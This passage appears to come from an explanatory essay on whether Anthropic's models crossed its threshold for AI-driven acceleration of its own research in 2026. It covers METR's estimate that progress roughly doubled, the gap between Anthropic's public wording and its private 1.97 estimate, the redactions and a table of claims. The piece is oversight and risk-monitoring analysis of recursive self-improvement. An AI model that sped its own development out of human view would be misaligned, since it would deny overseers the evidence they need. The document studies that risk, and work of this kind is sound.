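The official risk rating barely reflected this. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as still "low", but given with noticeably less conviction, partly because the best tests had become saturated. The rating may in fact have changed since February, because according to METR's account of that month's report, Anthropic called the risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another.

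METR had access to a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure of its claim. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

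The public sentence was literally consistent with the private estimate. But a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and nothing in it suggested that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. The company could have disclosed how close the estimate was to 2 without explaining how it was speeding up its research. METR published the 1.97 in November, so secrecy is a weak excuse for not giving readers a similar figure in August.

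Other public evidence didn't fill the gap. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In September, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from below 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Both figures show how much of the work AI was doing, but not how much faster the models were improving, which is what the threshold is about.

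That autumn's system cards came closer to a doubling. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts that card's estimated speedup at at least 1.5 times, and the Claude Haiku 5.5 card's at about 1.7 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.) An estimate of "at least 1.5" doesn't rule out 2, so a reader needs to know what else led Anthropic to find no sustained doubling.

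### How METR measured the pace

METR published two documents on 5 November. One is a review of the August risk report's section on automated research. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tries to measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and saw data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

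The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

For unreleased models, the relevant date was the day most Anthropic employees could start using them. The estimate depends heavily on these models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer models make a lasting change in pace more likely. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno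 a la IA* (2026), they also explain why METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. The rise reflects a change in the data, so it isn't by itself evidence of further acceleration.

The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

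Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The choice of starting period matters too. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate in the invented example were 13 points a year instead of 10, the current rate of 19 would be only about 1.5 times as fast, instead of 1.9 times.

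After weighing all its evidence, including material it could not publish, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Not everyone at METR agreed, and the conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where answers are easy to check. Progress on open-ended work may have been slower. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

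### How much of the change came from AI

Faster progress crosses Anthropic's threshold only if automated research plausibly contributed a lot to it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and the people interviewed gave different explanations. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the answer.

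In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in their own work. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR gave the polls very little weight. People answered them with little effort, and one person's productivity differs from the speed of a company.

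The figure of 12 and METR's figure of 2 can both be right. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which a researcher works for 50 and waits for training runs for the other 50. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the work takes about 4 hours, but the waiting still takes 50. The project now takes about 54 hours, so it is less than twice as fast.

METR discounted staff opinion in May, when that opinion supported a reassuring conclusion, and again in November, when it supported an alarming one. This consistency is a reason to trust METR's judgment about the evidence that readers can't see.

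### Whether the models crossed the threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the August report and covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Both conclusions can be true because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. A reader who sees that METR agreed with Anthropic should therefore check which claim it agreed with.

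Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her own reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, and the assessment concerns October, so it doesn't prove that the August claim about July's models was wrong. The 1.97 is better evidence, because it comes from figures that Anthropic had when it made the claim.

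Anthropic's best defence is that its policy and METR's assessment use different comparisons. METR compared the current pace with the pace in one earlier period, while the policy compares it partly with the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, the pace without AI would now be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then multiply that pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. If the pace has tripled, the same 80% share would put the pace without AI at 1.4 times the old one, and AI would multiply it by about 2.1. On this reading, METR's central estimate is below the threshold and the top of its range is above it. If "otherwise expect" means the old trend, the central estimate is right at the threshold.

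Because Anthropic said that its models had not crossed the threshold, the rule that can require an outside review of a heavily redacted report did not apply in August. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review but had not. METR was able to examine Anthropic's claim because the company invited it to.

### What Anthropic redacted and how it replied

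METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and disclose whether its findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

One missing part is the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop progress from speeding up further. METR reported seeing no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It also said its view had changed several times as it learned more, and that it wasn't confident in its current one. Readers can't see what changed METR's mind, so they can't judge whether another fact might change it again. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on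 its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the dangers METR was worried about.

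That is a serious argument for hiding research methods, since publishing a training technique that made progress much faster could help every competitor. It is a weaker argument for hiding evidence that would help readers judge the size of the speedup without explaining how to copy it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress ask to see the full report and subpoena Anthropic for it, which would allow some outside scrutiny without showing the methods to competitors.

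McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy. He helps approve Anthropic's risk reports, so his agreement with METR carries some weight, but the analysis would not be an independent check. Later in November, Anthropic again concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that its model had not crossed the threshold.

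METR had much more access in the autumn than in the spring, yet readers can check less of its reasoning. In May, readers could see the survey's wording and judge whether METR's criticisms were fair. METR's November conclusion is more important, but readers were given less of the evidence behind it.

### The claim, document by document

| Claim | Document | Evidence | What an outsider could verify |
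|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card and February 2026 risk report | Mainly a survey of 16 staff | The sample size, the five different first answers and the gaps in the argument, but not the questionnaire or the follow-up conversations |
| Anthropic's conclusion is right, but its evidence is inadequate | METR's May 2026 review | The questionnaire, correspondence, METR's own tests and months of public use | The quoted survey wording and the public evidence, but not the correspondence |
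| AI speeds up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2" | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Internal estimates, with the best tests saturated | Very little at the time; the 1.97 became public in November |
| The pace of progress shows no sustained doubling | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | An estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times | Whether the estimate rules out a doubling, but not the internal data behind it |
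| Risk from the July models was low, but they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold | METR's November 2026 review | The private version of the August report and other internal data | Whether the conclusion fits the published figures, but not the private report |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | METR's November 2026 assessment | Benchmark scores that include unreleased models, interviews and internal records | The general method and how much the estimate varies, but not the unreleased models or most of the key evidence |
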